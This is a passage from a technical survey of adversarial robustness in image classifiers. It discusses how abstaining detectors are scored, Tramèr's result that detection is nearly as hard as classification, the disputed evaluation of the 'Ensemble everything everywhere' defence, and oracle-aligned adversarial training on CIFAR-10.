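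Other detectors have done no better. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and many missed attacks even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use.

### What a refusal costs

A model with a detector can refuse to classify an input, and the three formulas don't settle whether a refusal is an error. The one-dimensional example, where the true boundary is at 0 and the attacker can move x by up to 0.1, shows how much this matters. Take the perfect classifier and let it refuse inputs close to the boundary. The table gives its corrupted-instance risk under three scoring rules:

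| Classifier | Every refusal is an error | Only refusing an unaltered input is an error | No refusal is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Refuses within 0.05 of the boundary | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refuses within 0.1 of the boundary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A different defence scores best under each rule. The rule in the last column is safe to use only with a second measure. *Playing it Safe* (2019) and *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) both leave refusals out of the adversarial error but count them in the ordinary error, so a model that refuses everything has an adversarial error of 0% and an ordinary error of 100%.

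Under the error-region definition, the perfect classifier that never refuses has zero risk by all three rules, so refusing can't lower it. The benefit of refusing shown in the table comes entirely from copied labels. A real model makes mistakes, and refusing to answer where it would have been wrong can help under either definition. Read literally, the prediction-change formula counts "I don't know" as another answer, so a model that always refuses has no adversarial examples.

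Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object to letting a defence refuse altered inputs without penalty. They tested a detector called CCAT on MNIST, with changes limited to 0.4. It refused only 1.8% of unaltered digits. For 75.5% of digits, it classified the original correctly and either refused or correctly classified every altered version they found. Yet for 99.3% of digits, an attacker could trigger a refusal with a change of 0.02 or less.

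Their alternative counts a refusal as an error if the change is smaller than some fraction α of the limit, and does not penalise refusals of larger changes. Setting α to 1 gives the first rule in the table, and setting it to 0 gives the second. When α went from 0 to 0.05, CCAT's failure rate rose from 24.5% to 99.4%, while the rate for Chen and colleagues' own method rose only from 9.6% to 9.7%. Their method runs a short attack on each input and refuses to answer if the model's prediction changes, so it uses the prediction-change definition as a test while the system is running. It still tends to refuse inputs with larger changes.

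The right value of α depends on the application and the attacker. A drone that detects an attack can fly back to base, but a self-driving car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over. A thief gains nothing when a stolen phone rejects a face, but someone who wants to disrupt a service may only need to make it reject its customers.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

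Even when refusing altered inputs is free, it helps less than one might expect. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector that is robust to changes of size ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is just as robust to changes of size ε/2. The classifier handles an altered input x' as follows:

1. Run the detector on x'. If it gives a label, use that label.
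2. If it refuses, search within ε/2 of x' for an input that it doesn't refuse, and use the label of that input.

Suppose the original x is within ε/2 of x', and the detector is robust at x. The search in the second step always finds a point, because x itself is in range and the detector doesn't refuse it. Any point it finds is at most ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly. A similar argument works in the other direction. In the one-dimensional example, a classifier that refuses inputs within 0.05 of the boundary has a risk of 0.05 under the second rule. The classifier that never refuses has the same risk if the attacker can move x by only 0.05.

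The search could take impossibly long for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't yield a usable classifier. Tramèr instead uses it to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known figure without extra data was about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he checked, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The results could still be right, because a very slow classifier might be that robust. But he points out that a lack of data seems to have limited robustness more than a lack of computing power. Later tests also broke many of these detectors completely.

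The proof also shows how to use a certified model as a detector, by rejecting every input whose certified radius is less than ε/2. If the model classifies x correctly with a certificate of at least that radius, an attacker who moves x by up to ε can't get one for a wrong answer, even though, as Cullen and colleagues had warned, attacked inputs can have certificates too. Otherwise, the certified balls around the two inputs would both contain the midpoint between them, and the model can't give that point two labels.

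### When the oracle cannot answer either

Suppose an attack turns a photograph of a horse into a blur in which people see no object. How a tester scores the model then depends on what the oracle is allowed to answer:

| What the tester does | Model answers "horse" | Model answers "dog" | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the original label | Right | Wrong | Wrong or free, depending on the rule |
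| Lets the oracle answer "un-labelable", and counts refusal as the matching answer | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Lets the oracle answer "un-labelable", and leaves such inputs out | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

Tramèr and colleagues use the last rule when they state the goal of robust classification. The middle rule makes more sense for a phone that should unlock only for its owner, since the phone should reject a meaningless pattern. The choice of rule also affects benchmark results. Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 invalid CIFAR-10 images, including ambiguous ones in which the original object had become imperceptible. A model that refused the ambiguous images would get them all wrong if every refusal counted as an error, but all right under the middle rule.

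### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" dispute

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, presented a defence that was meant to make a network classify images more as people do. It changes an ordinary image network in three ways:

1. The network receives each image at several resolutions at once, with random noise, small shifts and colour changes. This imitates the constant small movements of the eye.
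2. Several layers of the network each make their own prediction. An attack that makes the final answer "car" often leaves the predictions of earlier layers at "dog".
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that no single layer can dominate.

For example, suppose three layers give "dog" and "car" scores of (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 20), where an attack has fooled only the third. The average score is 3 for "dog" and 7.7 for "car", so averaging gives the wrong answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's top score, which gives (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest score in each class, which is already 0 here. Finally it takes the median in each class, 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", and the answer is "dog". (When the predictions come from layers of one network, the defence uses a high-ranking score such as the third highest in place of the median.)

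Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, against AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%, both above the previous records. They also found that attacks on the network produced recognisable pictures of the target class, and proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

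In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported that an attack designed for this defence reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Fort found that their code broke the size limit. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255, enough for noise to overwhelm the picture. The four researchers acknowledged the mistake in December. In January 2025, Fort's *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* described the error and reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under attacks that kept to the limit.

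In February 2025 the evaluators issued a corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, first posted in 2024), which includes results from a second team. They trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. In the table, each of the last three attacks adds something to the one above it:

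| Attack, limited to 8/255 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Aimed at a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over many random versions of the image | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning, including a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

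The cause was gradient masking. CrossMax and the random changes made the loss so uneven that AutoAttack couldn't use its gradients to find the adversarial examples that existed. The evaluators didn't have the larger models behind the 72%, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released them, and testing on 100 images leaves an uncertainty of several percentage points. Neither limitation comes close to explaining a drop from 62% to 11%. Correcting the coding error showed that the defence was weak rather than worthless, but it did not restore the original claim.

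Fort's other argument concerns the definition and does not depend on any coding error. He noticed that some attacks within the limit also changed what people saw. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people chose the same classes as the network, road and mountain, though the original images showed a house and the sea. The benchmark counts both images as failures, so he concluded that researchers should reconsider how they measure robustness.

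This is weak evidence about the defence. Fort chose the two images, gives no vote counts and doesn't mention showing the audience the unaltered pictures or copies with random noise. A short list of classes also encourages people to guess. The evaluators found that some perturbations in their own adversarial images were clearly interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, while others didn't seem to be. But they didn't ask people for labels either, and a perturbation can contain a faint apple without making a picture of the sea look like an apple.

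Bartoldson and colleagues provide better evidence for Fort's general point. People were about 25% less accurate on their attacked images than on the unaltered versions, and about 28% of the attacked images had lost their true label. At 11% accuracy, the defence here fails on 89 of 100 images. If 28% of those failures, or 25 images, were invalid, removing them would raise the score to 11 out of 75, or about 15%. The score would return to 62% only if 82 of the 89 images were invalid.

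Even 15% may be too high. If one attack alters an image of a house so that people also see a road, another attack might still fool the network while leaving the house recognisable. A tester would have to search again for such an attack before removing the image. Neither side seems to have published a larger test with people since.

Zhang and colleagues note that attacks on many robust networks produce recognisable pictures, but so do attacks on this network, which has little robustness. The same was true of an earlier defence, ME-Net. A defence can therefore look good by a perceptual standard and still fail the ordinary test within a norm ball.

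### Training that tries to follow the oracle

If some allowed changes keep the true label and others alter it, a network should ideally ignore those that keep it and respond to those that alter it. Addepalli and colleagues tried to train for this on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16/255, at which some attacked images look unchanged and others look partly like another class. They wanted the model to resist changes that keep the label and match the oracle on changes that alter it. They allowed any output on inputs that have no label.

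Nobody can label millions of attacked images during training, so they generate each kind of change by a method that tends to produce it. They raise the size of the attacks gradually. Up to 12/255, which they consider imperceptible, the training is ordinary adversarial training. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of step:

- For changes that may alter the label, they attack the network at a limit at least as large as the final one, then shrink the change to the current limit. The network learns to give the shrunken version a mixture of its predictions for the original and for the full-sized attack.
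- For changes that should keep the label, the attack raises the loss while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original small. The network learns to give the result the same prediction as the original.

In the frog example, suppose the network gives the original a 90% chance of being a frog and the full-sized attack a 20% chance. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the target for the version in between is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. Ordinary adversarial training would set the target for "frog" at 100%.

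The method uses LPIPS, instead of a person, to check that the picture still looks the same. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS couldn't separate the two kinds of change when computed with an ordinary network, but could when computed with an adversarially trained one. They therefore compute it with an averaged copy of the network being trained. For the larger attacks, they also use the network's own predictions in place of the oracle's. The method therefore relies on the network's current approximation of human perception, and nothing in the training corrects that approximation if it is wrong.

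With a large network, the method was as accurate on unaltered images as the best earlier method without extra data (85.3% against 85.4%), and more accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255 (58.0% against 56.2%). At 16/255, they used two attacks that don't rely on gradients and usually keep the label, and accuracy rose from 30.9% to 35.3%. Removing parts of the method from a smaller network gave a more surprising result. The columns for 8/255 and 16/255 show accuracy under a strong gradient-based attack:

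| Version | Unaltered images | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |
| Without LPIPS | 78.5% | 50.6% | 24.1% |
| Without the mixed predictions | 79.3% | 50.6% | 23.7% |
| Without either | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |

The full method scores lowest at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the higher score without LPIPS to the stronger attacks used in training. But gradient-based attacks on robust networks also tend to alter the true label, and the test still counts only the original label as correct. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the version without either part is therefore the better defence at this limit. The full method might be better under the error-region definition, but people would have to label the attacked images to find out.

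These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the record at 8/255 had passed 75% by the end of 2024.

The table brings together how each kind of defence fares. "Limit" means the largest change the defender planned for.

| Defence | Error-region | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Perception | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Helps if allowed changes keep the true label | Helps within the limit | Helps within the limit, which is what it trains for | Helps against unnoticed changes within the limit | Weak if the attacker can exceed the limit |
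| Certified model | Proven only if the original answer is right and the true label is constant | Proven within the ball | Proven if the original answer is right | Proven only for unnoticed changes within the ball | Proven only if the attacker must stay within the ball |
| Feature squeezing | Fails against informed attackers if the images keep their class | Untested against a search limited to 0.3 on MNIST; fails at 18/255 on CIFAR-10 | Same as prediction-change | Probably fails on CIFAR-10, though nobody tested people | Fails against informed attackers |
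| Refusing to answer | Depends on the cost of refusal and on whether "un-labelable" is an answer | Depends on whether a refusal counts as a changed answer | Depends on the cost of refusal | Depends on the cost of refusal | Stops attackers who need acceptance, but may help those who want disruption |
| Oracle-aligned training | Aims at this, but nobody has checked it with people | Allows some changes of answer on purpose | Better at 8/255, but can lose points at 16/255 | Uses LPIPS in place of people | Untested against attackers with no distance limit |
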